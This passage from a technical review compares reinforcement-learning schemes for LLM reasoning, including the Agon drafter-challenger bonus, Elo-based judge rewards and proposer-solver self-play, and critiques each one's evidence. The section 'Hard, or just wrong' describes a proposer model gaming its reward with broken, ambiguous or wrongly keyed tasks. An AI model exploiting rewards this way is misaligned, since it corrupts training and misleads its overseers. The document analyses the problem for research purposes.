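Beliaev offers a second explanation for why the bonus works. It may simply give more weight to correct answers in hard situations, which would not require a game. The Agon experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

For the model, the formula gives a correct answer a weight of 3 instead of 2 when it follows a failed draft. This favours recovering from a bad draft, but it doesn't directly favour hard problems, because all the attempts in a group are at the same problem. On the hardest problems every draft fails, so the bonus is available to the whole group and cancels out.

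Beliaev also argues that the bonus makes up for the unfairness of comparing attempts that read different drafts. Suppose five attempts read correct drafts and four of them succeed, while five read failed drafts and one succeeds. With plain correctness, the attempts that read correct drafts get an average advantage of +0.6 and the others −0.6. The bonus shrinks these to +0.44 and −0.44. But the model didn't choose which draft to read, so the draft's effect is a baseline. By the earlier argument it should mostly add noise, so correcting for it is probably not the main reason the bonus helps.

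Other methods weight questions by difficulty without using a rival. In *Harder Is Better*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) show that the absolute advantages in a GRPO group of $G$ attempts, a fraction $p$ of them correct, add up to $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For eight attempts, that is 8 for an even split but only 5.3 for a single success. They divide by the mean absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation, which makes the total $G$ for every question with both correct and wrong attempts, and then give extra weight to questions with a low success rate. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the average score over six mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% with GRPO to 39.8%. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) earlier gave larger updates to correct answers on hard questions and larger penalties to wrong answers on easy ones.

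A gain of two points is far smaller than the 15-point gap between Agon's runs with and without the bonus. This doesn't rule out the weighting explanation, because the models and benchmarks differ, and weighting whole questions is not the same as weighting attempts by the draft they read. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that the rarity of correct attempts holds back learning on truly hard questions. Neither a larger weight on successes nor the bonus helps when there are no successes.

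An experiment could separate the explanations by showing the model the same drafts in every run and changing only the rule for paying the bonus:

- In one run, a correct answer earns the bonus if its own draft failed, as in Agon.
- In another, the training program shuffles the drafts' results within each group before paying the bonus, so the same number of attempts are eligible but the payments have no connection to the drafts that the model read.
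- In a third, a frozen copy of the starting model attempts the problem several times with each draft, and a correct answer earns a bonus proportional to how often the frozen copy failed. The average bonus matches the first run's.

If the shuffled bonus works as well as the real one, neither explanation is right. If the frozen copy's bonus works as well, difficulty weighting is enough and the reward doesn't need the live rival's results. The real bonus would have to beat both to give evidence that a rival improving alongside the model helps. Each run would need several repetitions, since Agon's results come from single runs.

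*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a similar control in a different setting, training a model to judge whether a program has a bug. One scheme rewarded a claimed counterexample only if a checker confirmed it, while the control gave rewards at random, at the starting model's success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start of training, but they could lead to opposite results, which shows that the average size of a reward doesn't determine what the model learns.

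### Win-or-lose rewards from a judge

Open-ended tasks have no $c(a)$ or $c(b)$, but a judge can still compare two answers. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, pay attempt $o_i$ at prompt $q$ according to whether a judge $J$ prefers it to an opponent's answer:

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\{J(q, o_i, o^{\text{opp}}) = \text{policy wins}\}$$

The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and GRPO normalizes it as usual. All the attempts in a group face the same opponent answer, which the researchers generated in advance. This answer doesn't cancel out, even though the whole group shares it, because each attempt must beat it to win.

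Suppose the judge's comparisons follow a hidden quality score, and four attempts have qualities 3, 5, 6 and 8. An opponent of quality 4 beats only the weakest attempt, which gets an advantage of −1.73 while the others get +0.58. An opponent of quality 7 loses only to the strongest, which gets +1.73 while the others get −0.58. If the reward were the difference in quality, the two opponents would produce identical advantages. An opponent of quality 2 would lose to every attempt and one of quality 9 would beat them all, so in either case every advantage would be zero.

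The opponent therefore needs to be about as strong as the model. Elo-Evolve uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. After each batch, the model's rating changes by

$$\sum_i K(S_i - E_i), \qquad E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{M_i} - R)/400}}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E_i$ is the win rate that the ratings predict, $R$ and $R_{M_i}$ are the ratings of the model and its opponent, and $K$ is 32. For each prompt, the program picks an opponent with probability proportional to $e^{-|R - R_M|/T}$. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, starts at 1350 and its three opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. With $T = 200$, it initially meets them about 79%, 18% and 4% of the time, and it meets the stronger ones more often as its rating rises. An answer more than 300 words longer than the opponent's automatically loses, because judges may favour length.

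The results after 500 steps are mixed. The first two columns are percentages from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following. The second adjusts for answer length. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 33.6 | 7.84 |
| Scores from a reward model | 49.0 | 37.4 | 7.79 |
| One fixed opponent, Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2 | 35.8 | 7.99 |
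| One fixed opponent, Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2 | 35.6 | 7.89 |
| One fixed opponent, Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 34.3 | 7.86 |
| Elo-Evolve | 51.2 | 38.0 | 7.82 |

Elo-Evolve ties with the best fixed opponent on win rate and leads scoring by 0.6 points once length is controlled. The comparison with scoring is also confounded, because WorldPM produced the scores while Qwen3-14B made the pairwise judgments.

On MT-Bench, Elo-Evolve scored 8.04 at step 300, then fell slightly below the untrained model. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues attribute the drop to deterioration in Qwen3-8B, the main opponent at that stage. But the opponents' answers were fixed in advance, so Qwen3-8B could not have deteriorated. The scores they cite for the decline, 8.15 and 7.86, belong to the model trained only against Qwen3-8B. More likely, both training runs got worse in the same way.

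The case for comparing rather than scoring rests partly on a separate test with 1,086 pieces of creative writing that experts had graded from 1 to 5. Qwen3-14B's own scores were useless, with almost no relation to the experts' ($R^2 = 0.003$). Its comparisons were slightly better than guessing, agreeing with the experts 55% of the time for pieces one grade apart and 64% for pieces three grades apart. The paper reports that comparison was 4.5 times less noisy, but that figure is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a slope close to zero.

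*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) supports the general claim with other judges. Comparing answers was more accurate than scoring them for both models tested, and the gap was larger for the stronger model. That model's scores clustered at 0 and 9, so half of the pairs tied. In GRPO, a group whose scores all tie provides no training signal.

Elo-Evolve suggests using the same comparisons in mathematics and code when all attempts are right or all are wrong, because a judge could still prefer a shorter or clearer solution. The paper does not test this.

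### Ranking attempts that are equally correct

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Teach-to-Reason*, did test it on questions about chest X-rays. A "Teacher" model, which sees the correct answer and the radiologist's report, writes ten reference lines of reasoning. A judge compares the trained model's reasoning with each one, and the share of comparisons the trained model wins is its competition score, $s_i$. The Teacher improves by competing against a frozen copy of itself.

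When the attempts at a question differ in correctness, the competition score only ranks right attempts against each other and wrong attempts against each other, so good reasoning can't lift a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose two attempts are right, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.3 and 0.1. All have the proper format, which earns 1, and a right answer earns 1 more. Subtracting the mean reward gives advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 (this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation). The program then standardizes the competition scores within each pair to +1 and −1, scales them to 90% of the largest size that wouldn't change any advantage's sign, and adds them to the advantages. The result is +0.95, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.95.

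When all the attempts have the same correctness and format, the training signal comes only from their scores. The program finds the highest cut-off at which the scores at or below it add up to less than 0.3 times the sum of the scores above it. For four attempts with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, the cut falls between 0.6 and 0.1, and subtracting the mean score gives advantages of +0.425, +0.225, −0.275 and −0.375. In some other cases, the program also raises the upper group so that its attempts all have positive advantages and the lower group's all have negative ones. If the scores are too close together to split, the group provides no training signal.

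This rewards better reasoning when all the attempts are right, but makes some wrong answers more probable when all are wrong. The judge has the correct answer and looks for reasoning that supports it, which should favour near misses but isn't guaranteed to. Reinforcing wrong answers is the main risk of reviving silent groups, and the conversion bonus doesn't have this risk.

Most of the benefit came from silent groups. These are averages over six chest X-ray benchmarks for the smaller of two models, Qwen3-VL-2B:

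| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0 |
| Correctness and format only | 25.8 |
| Plus ranking in mixed groups only | 27.6 |
| Plus the rebuilt signal in uniform groups only | 37.1 |
| Both (average of three training stages) | 36.1 |
| Competition score added directly to the reward | 34.3 |

Ranking within mixed groups added less than 2 points, while rebuilding the signal in groups that were all correct or all wrong added 11. The ablation doesn't separate the gains from those two kinds of group. The baseline is also weak, because ordinary training made the model worse than it started. On the 4B model, where ordinary training left accuracy about the same, the full method's final stage averaged 39.9%, compared with 34.4% for training that rewarded only correctness and format.

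As with Elo-Evolve, an opponent that is too strong gives no training signal. Han and colleagues also trained the 2B model against four fixed Teachers of increasing strength. It averaged 33% to 34% when trained against the two weaker Teachers. Against the two stronger ones, its competition score stayed near zero and it averaged 27%, about the same as with no training.

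## Two models solving the same problem against each other

Agon (Beliaev, July 2026) gives each attempt in a group a different draft to read, as the conversion bonus requires. Each trained model's score comes from a single training run.

### One training step

In each step, one model is the drafter and the other is the challenger. For every problem in the batch:

1. The drafter writes eight solutions to the plain question.
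2. The training program takes the summary that the drafter writes after its private reasoning, and removes the final answer. It throws away the reasoning itself, which can run to thousands of tokens.
3. The challenger writes eight solutions, one after reading each summary. Its prompt calls the summary an attempt that may or may not be correct, and tells the challenger to check it and solve the problem independently.
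4. The verifier marks all sixteen solutions.
5. GRPO normalizes the drafter's eight rewards as one group and the challenger's eight as another, and updates both models.

The models swap roles in the next step, so each learns both jobs.

Beliaev illustrates the exchange with an invented example. The drafter integrates $x\sqrt{1-x^2}$ from 0 to 1, drops a minus sign and gets a negative value. The challenger notices that the function is never negative in that range, restores the sign and answers 1/3. Removing the final answer hides little here, because a reader can easily finish a derivation that lacks only its last line. Beliaev acknowledges this and calls the removal a precaution against copying.

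A format term adds up to 0.5 to every reward. Without it, the rewards for one draft and the solution paired with it are:

| Draft | Challenger's solution | Drafter earns | Challenger earns | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| right | wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| wrong | right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drafter's reward depends only on its own answer, while the challenger earns more when the drafter fails, so the game is competitive but not zero-sum. The drafter also has no incentive to write a misleading summary.

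Both models' rewards depend on final answers, and the drafter gets the same reward whatever the challenger does with the draft. Neither model gets a score for its reasoning, and the bonus only changes how much a correct answer counts. This is hard to reconcile with Beliaev's description of the method, in which the rival implicitly grades the reasoning and a draft loses if the challenger exploits its flaws.

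### Two adapters on one frozen model

Training two separate models would double the memory needed, so Agon uses low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a model's weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a small correction $UV$, where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. Agon's two models share the same $W$, and each has its own $U$ and $V$. The second adapter adds about 10 million parameters, or 2% of the base model.

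If the two adapters started identical and received identical updates, they would stay identical. Beliaev therefore starts one at zero, where it has no effect, and the other with a little random noise. Their updates also differ, because on each problem one drafts while the other challenges. They still begin as almost the same model, so any difference in what they are good at has to develop during training.

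### Results on Qwen3-0.6B

Beliaev trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, on 3,000 problems from the hard part of a mathematics collection called DeepMath-103K, and tested it on 300 others. Every trained method generated 16 attempts per training problem. At test time, a trained pair works as it did in training: one adapter drafts, and the other reads the summary and gives the final answer. That takes two passes, so some of the controls also get two:

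- In two-pass GRPO, a model trained with ordinary GRPO revises its own first answer.
- In self-refinement, a single adapter trains on revising its own earlier attempts.
- In the untrained pair, two samples from the base model each revise their answer after reading the other's.
- Cooperative exchange is Agon without the bonus, so a correct answer always earns 2.

| Method | Passes | Solved (%) | 95% interval | Tokens in the last pass |
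|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1 | 23 | 18–28 | 6,100 |
| GRPO | 1 | 30 | 25–35 | 8,100 |
| Competitive reward, shared hidden rival | 1 | 32 | 27–38 | 7,400 |
| Self-refinement | 2 | 32 | 27–38 | 7,900 |
| Untrained pair | 2 | 34 | 29–40 | 6,900 |
| Two-pass GRPO | 2 | 35 | 30–41 | 8,000 |
| Cooperative exchange | 2 | 46 | 40–52 | 5,100 |
| Agon | 2 | 61 | 55–67 | 3,500 |

The name "cooperative exchange" is slightly misleading, because the models don't share a reward and the challenger gets the same prompt as in Agon, including the instruction to win by being right where the opponent is wrong.

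Two further variants each changed one part of Agon. The first used the margin reward, which on average trains the model in the same direction as rewarding correctness alone, and scored 49%. The second kept the roles fixed, with one adapter always drafting and the other always challenging, and scored 52%.

### How much of the gain comes from competition

Agon scores about twice as high as GRPO, but Agon gets two passes and GRPO only one. Two-pass GRPO is a fairer comparison, and it scores 35%, 26 points below Agon. Beliaev also says that Agon gains about eight times as much as the untrained pair. That ratio compares gains of 31 and 4 points over GRPO's score, although the untrained pair doesn't use GRPO. Measured from the untrained model's 23%, Agon gains 38 points and the pair gains 11, a ratio of about three and a half.

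Agon differs from two-pass GRPO not only in the bonus but also in having a second adapter and drafts from a different model. Only the comparison with cooperative exchange, 61% against 46%, isolates the effect of the bonus. With 300 test problems, sampling of the problems alone gives this 15-point difference a standard error of about 4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to which problems were in the test.

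Chance in training is harder to rule out, because a second run with different random numbers could have given a different result. Other studies give a rough idea of how much runs vary. In *PRIOR* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter vision model had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 1.1 points in overall accuracy, depending on how the model was prepared, and of up to 3.4 points on a single benchmark. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1 point for 7B coding models and under 0.5 for 32B models. Agon may well vary more, since its model is much smaller and each adapter's training depends on the other's output. But a 15-point difference would fall within two standard deviations of chance only if single runs had a standard deviation of more than 5 points.

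I would not apply the same confidence to the smaller gaps.

The results for the margin reward (49%) and cooperative exchange (46%) are indistinguishable, as the theory predicts. The gain from swapping roles, from 52% to 61%, is only about two standard errors.

Beliaev also tested each pair of adapters in both orders, with either one drafting, and reported the order that scored higher on the test problems. If the two orders were equally good, picking the higher score would add about 1.6 points on average. This hardly affects the comparison with cooperative exchange, which was scored the same way, but it slightly favors Agon in the comparison with two-pass GRPO.

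Even if the 15 points are real, the bonus may work by giving extra weight to hard cases, which would not require a rival that improves. No independent group appears to have replicated Agon or published a criticism of it. In late July 2026, Beliaev's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, had no linked models or datasets.

### The drafter alone, and shorter solutions

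After training, the drafter working alone solved 46% of the problems, against 30% for GRPO. This could be the most useful result in the study, because it needs no second pass at test time. It is also surprising, because each adapter drafts in only half of the steps, in groups of 8 instead of 16, and so makes about a quarter as many attempts at plain problems as the GRPO model.

Beliaev suggests that learning to check a draft also helps a model solve problems from scratch. Summaries may also make some very hard problems solvable, so that fewer groups consist entirely of failures and more provide a training signal. Cooperative exchange would have the same advantage. Beliaev didn't test a cooperatively trained drafter on its own, so it isn't clear whether the bonus improved the first pass, the second pass or both.

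GRPO lengthened the model's solutions from 6,100 to 8,100 tokens, while Agon's final pass averaged 3,500. Beliaev doesn't report the length of Agon's drafts. If they were as long as GRPO's solutions, the draft and final pass would total about 11,600 tokens, more than one GRPO pass but less than two.

Some of the shortening probably comes from having a solution to start from. When the summary came from a correct draft, the challenger averaged only 2,300 tokens. It could have been checking the solution efficiently or doing something close to copying it, and we can't tell which from the token counts.

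A side experiment used competition to shorten solutions further. When both models were right, the challenger earned an extra 0.5 if its solution was shorter than the draft. The final pass fell from 3,500 tokens to 2,600, and accuracy barely changed (60% instead of 61%). Wrong answers can't earn the bonus, so the model has no direct incentive to give up correctness for brevity.

### Larger models, other families and code

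The gain over GRPO shrinks as the base model gets stronger. Here GRPO gets one pass and Agon two:

| Base model | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | Agon (%) | Agon's lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23 | 30 | 61 | 31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38 | 46 | 70 | 24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52 | 59 | 71 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (Google) | 50 | 58 | 73 | 15 |

The larger models have no cooperative or two-pass GRPO runs for comparison, so these results support the recipe as a whole but don't show that competition matters in it. If a second pass added 5 points to GRPO's score on Qwen3-4B, as it did on the smallest model, Agon's lead there would shrink to about 7 points, less than two standard errors. The two models in each pair are adapters on the same base model, so the table covers several model families but no pairs that mix them.

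The Qwen3-0.6B models also did better on two easier mathematics tests without further training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the untrained model scored 62%, the GRPO model 68% and the Agon model 75%. On MATH-500 they scored 45%, 52% and 64%.

The code experiment does have a cooperative run. Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy competitive-programming problems, with unit tests as the verifier. The model solved 18% of 300 held-out problems before training, 24% after GRPO, 29% after cooperative exchange and 34% after Agon. The order matches the mathematics results, but Agon's 5-point lead over cooperative exchange is well within sampling noise.

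### Comparable strength

Beliaev argues that Agon needs two models of about equal strength that make different mistakes, but did not test either condition. If one model is much stronger, Beliaev expects the weaker one to imitate it, which would turn the contest into distillation (training one model to reproduce another's output).

The reward formula also makes a mismatch a problem, because the bonus cancels out when every draft in a group fails and can't be earned when every draft succeeds. The drafter therefore needs middling strength relative to the problems, which isn't quite the same as matching the challenger's strength.

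Most evidence about unequal models comes from combining them after training, not from training them together. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, had one model merge six answers to each prompt. The merged answers had a length-controlled win rate of 59.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when the six came from different models, and 65.7% when all six came from the strongest model. That model scored 53.1% alone and the other five between 25% and 44%, so mixing lowered the average quality of the answers being merged. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), by contrast, mixed teams beat copies of one model in most settings. Differences in how closely the models matched in strength might explain the disagreement.

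Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, derived a limit on what a weaker partner can add. Let the weaker model solve a share $p_1$ of problems and the stronger one a share $p_2$, and count a problem as solved if either model solves it. The pair's gain over the stronger model alone is then

$$\Delta = P(\text{weaker right, stronger wrong}) \le \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_2)$$

A partner that solves 10% of problems can add at most 10 percentage points, and if the stronger model already solves 95%, the partner can add at most 5.

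Training with a weaker partner doesn't have to hold the stronger model back. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write solutions jointly with a frozen weaker model, and updated it only on its own tokens. On its own, the trained model did about as well as one trained with ordinary GRPO, and it kept nearly all of that performance when it shared the reasoning steps with the weaker model. But the two models were cooperating, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a strong and a weak model compete.

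### Different mistakes

A pair is useful only if one model solves problems that the other fails. If each solves a share $p$ of problems and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then when one fails, the other, working alone, succeeds with probability $p(1-\rho)$.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between models of different sizes in the same family, and 0.47 between families. With $p = 0.46$, the score of Agon's drafter alone, a second attempt by the same model would solve about 8 problems in every 100 that the drafter failed, and a model from another family would solve about 13. These numbers are only a rough guide because Liu's models are far larger than Agon's, but they suggest that using a different family helps and that trying again with the same model provides more than half of the benefit.

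The two adapters in Agon share a base model, which probably makes their mistakes more alike than those of two separate models. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen trained versions of two small base models, most of them released by different groups, on problems that the base models rarely solved. Averaged over several runs, the pattern of which problems improved was stable for each base model and largely specific to it, since the average gains on the two bases correlated at only 0.25.

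Individual runs were noisier. The gains of two runs from different groups on the same base typically had a correlation of 0.50 for one base and 0.33 for the other. Two adapters can therefore improve on somewhat different problems. However, Duan's runs used different data and algorithms, while Agon's adapters train on the same problems at the same time.

The two adapters may also be limited in how far they can diverge. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the problems a model solved after RL were nearly a subset of those the base model could already solve, given enough attempts. If that holds for Agon, both adapters are mostly limited to the same set of problems. Other studies have found that longer training does expand this set, so the question isn't settled.

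Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% on the other, where it would give 13%. The overlap was larger for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models. This makes it harder to choose partners for Agon, because the strongest models available may also make the most similar mistakes.

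The overlap depends heavily on the task:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.
- In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the correlation between the scores of models from the same three companies ranged from −0.45 on a molecule-design task to +0.50 on a route-planning task.

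Mathematics looks more favourable, at least when models' wrong answers are compared. Liu found that four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of a broad multiple-choice test. But the conversion bonus depends on which problems each model fails, and two models can fail the same problem with different wrong answers. Shared wrong answers also matter because a challenger is probably more likely to accept a draft containing a mistake it would have made itself.

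The results in *CORE* are discouraging because the two models it paired mostly failed the same problems. Mishra and colleagues paired Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning with Mistral's Ministral-3-3B-Reasoning, which is about equally strong. Before any joint training, counting a problem as solved if either model solved it added only 1 to 3 points to the better model's score. On their mathematics test with two attempts per model, that implies an error correlation of about 0.8, well above Liu's figures.

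It may be possible to pick a good partner before training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) took 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space was saved by compressing two models' answers together. A small saving suggests that the texts share little structure. On ten other benchmarks, pairs with less shared structure also shared fewer wrong answers, even after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Agreement beyond chance fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The effect is modest, but the measurement takes much less compute than a training run.

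Beliaev hypothesizes that the two adapters in Agon have different blind spots but did not measure this. A simple, direct test would be to run each trained adapter alone on the held-out problems several times and count the problems that only one of them solves. Two sets of attempts by a single adapter would provide the baseline.

### Similar methods without a contest

*Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes CORY, an earlier method with much the same structure as Agon, although Beliaev doesn't cite it. Two copies of one model take turns as a "pioneer", which answers a question, and an "observer", which answers after reading the pioneer's response. Both receive the sum of their two scores. The observer can't change the pioneer's score, so that score is a baseline for the observer. The pioneer has an incentive to write answers that help the observer, because they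 affect the observer's score.

Ma and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and Llama-2 to solve grade-school mathematics. CORY trained more stably than PPO and better balanced reward against drift from the original model. They added the role swap because an observer that always sees another answer can come to depend on it, which may also be part of why swapping helped in Agon. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes CORY as a minimal form of training in which one model produces and another revises. Agon's cooperative run doesn't use CORY's shared reward, so no controlled comparison has yet tested the conversion bonus against a shared team reward.

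In *CORE*, each model first makes two independent attempts at a problem. If any attempt succeeds, the program turns it into a hint with the answer removed and usually shows the hint to the models on a further attempt. A model that failed at first but succeeds with the hint earns a "rescue bonus." This rewards a model for learning from a partner that succeeded, whereas Agon rewards it for succeeding where its partner failed. *CORE* also rewards the models for reasoning differently from each other.

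After this training, the overlap between the Phi and Ministral models shrank only a little on most tests. With two attempts each, the pair solved 92.1% of the mathematics test, against 90.0% for the better model alone. The Qwen pair gained more, scoring 80.8% against 72.5%. These pair scores assume that someone can always pick out the right answer, and they allow four attempts against two for a single model, so part of the gain comes from the extra attempts. On AIME problems, a team of three models that chose answers by majority vote scored 81.2%, against 78.5% for its best member.

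*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) trains different models together, even when they split text into tokens differently. The models can share whole attempts, reward averages or only outcomes, and sharing outcomes gave the best balance between stable training and learning from a partner's successes. Agon's design would also allow different models, because the drafter and challenger exchange ordinary text. Pairing two model families would test whether it helps for the models to make different mistakes, but Beliaev leaves that for future work.

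## One model sets the problems and another solves them

In proposer-solver training, a model writes the training problems, which in the methods so far came from people or existing datasets. The proposer (some papers call it the challenger) writes a task, and the solver attempts it several times. The solver earns reward for succeeding, and the proposer earns reward for writing a task that is hard for the solver. The hope is to train without a human-written problem set, on problems that get harder as the solver improves.

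### Rewarding difficulty

The share of the solver's attempts that succeed is the solve rate, $s$. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave the proposer what has become the most common reward:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

The reward is zero for the groups that Bay and Yearick call silent, from which the solver would learn nothing. Without the zero at $s = 0$, impossible tasks would receive the highest reward.

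*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rule that gives the proposer a reward of either 0 or 1. On arithmetic and algebra, the proposer gets 0 if the solver's answers are all the same or all different, and 1 otherwise. On programming tasks, where the proposer also writes five unit tests, it gets 1 if the solver's program passes some of the tests but not all.

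Three other systems vary the formula:

- Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use $1 - 2|s - \tfrac12|$, which is highest when half of the attempts succeed. Here $s$ is the share of attempts that agree with the majority answer.
- Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, present a system called PasoDoble. Its proposer earns $1.1 - s$, but nothing if $s$ is 0.2 or less.
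- Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, have the proposer plant bugs in software. It earns $1 - 1.8s$ for a valid bug, −0.8 if all or none of the attempts fix it, and −1 if the bug fails automatic checks.

With eight attempts, and leaving out bonuses for variety, the proposer earns:

| Attempts that succeed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
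|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| R-Zero | – | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| PasoDoble | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.1 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | −0.8 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.575 | −0.8 |

The last row is the first row multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so after normalization the two rules are identical for valid tasks and differ only in how much weight they give an invalid one.

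The solver's own reward contains no rival term in any of these systems. Competition reaches the solver only through the tasks it receives.

Most of these games are not strictly zero-sum, or even constant-sum. Under Absolute Zero's rule, the solver's average reward is $s$ and the proposer's is $1-s$ (ignoring format penalties), so they add up to 1 unless every attempt fails, when both are 0. That exception is deliberate, because otherwise the proposer would do best by writing impossible tasks. Zhang and colleagues call PasoDoble "(partially) zero-sum" for a similar reason. In R-Zero, both models gain when a very hard question, such as one the solver gets right 20% of the time, becomes slightly easier. In Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL, a single model plays both roles, so an update to one role also changes the other.

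The proposer's best target also depends on the number of attempts. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$, Absolute Zero's rule pays on average

$$1 - p - (1-p)^8$$

with eight attempts. The last term is the reward lost when all eight fail. The maximum, about 0.65, is at $p \approx 0.26$. With 64 attempts the best target would fall to about 6%, because the proposer could write much harder tasks without much risk that every attempt fails.

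### Hard, or just wrong

You can't tell from the solve rate whether a task is hard or broken. If a task is hard, its answer key is right, and one attempt in eight succeeds, the proposer earns 0.875. It earns the same reward for an easy task with a wrong key if seven attempts give the right answer and are marked wrong, while the eighth makes a mistake that happens to match the key.

The second task trains the solver toward a wrong answer. The solver's mistaken attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, while each correct attempt gets −0.38.

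Luck of this kind can be worth exploiting even when it is rare. If each attempt has a 5% chance of matching the incorrect answer key, at least one of eight attempts will match it 34% of the time. The proposer then earns 0.29 on average, about the same as for a sound task that the solver gets right 70% of the time.

Ambiguous questions are even better for the proposer under R-Zero's rule. An invented example is "How many ways can two people sit on three chairs?", where the answer is 6 if it matters who sits where and 3 if it doesn't. If the solver's attempts split evenly between the two readings, the proposer earns the full reward of 1.

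Chen and colleagues give an example as a sign that their proposer was learning to write harder arithmetic problems. After 20 steps, it posed $384 \div (52 \times 2) + 7^3 - 111$. The answer is about 235.69, but the solver rounded $384 \div 104$ down to 3 and answered 235. The solver's reward in that experiment came from a majority vote, so if most attempts had rounded down too, training would have reinforced the mistake.

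Writing invalid, ambiguous or unsolvable tasks is a form of reward hacking, even if the proposer doesn't intend it. Training reinforces a badly worded question that earned a high reward just as it would a good one.

### Three sources of answer keys

How much of this happens depends on where the answer key comes from. The proposer and solver usually start as the same model, so neither is a reliable source of answers to problems that the solver finds hard.

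R-Zero alternates between training two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver. The proposer trains first, for five steps, while the solver stays fixed, and is penalized for writing similar questions. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The program keeps the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one. The solver then trains on these for 15 steps, with its most common answer to each question as the answer key.

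After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.6% to 49.9% (other tables in the paper put the final score at 49.1%). But the answer keys became less accurate with each round. Huang and colleagues checked the keys for 200 questions per round, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct, and found that 79% were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

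A second check used Gemini as the reference and followed the training for a fourth round. It also included a version in which one model played both roles. All figures are percentages:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models: keys that were right | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |
| Two models: mathematics score | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| One model: keys that were right | 63.4 | 46.6 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
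| One model: mathematics score | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |

Wrong answer keys are an obvious possible cause of the drop after round three, but the evidence is mixed. With two models, the score peaked when half of the keys were wrong. A smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its keys were still right. Wilson and colleagues found that scattered errors tend to cancel, which would explain why the solver tolerated so many wrong keys. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-written data may itself cause the decline, by reducing variety or amplifying the model's biases.

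The paper also concludes that the questions became harder, because the solver from round one scored 59% on the first round's questions and 47% on the third's. Some of that drop could come from badly posed questions, since a model would also disagree with GPT-4o on those.

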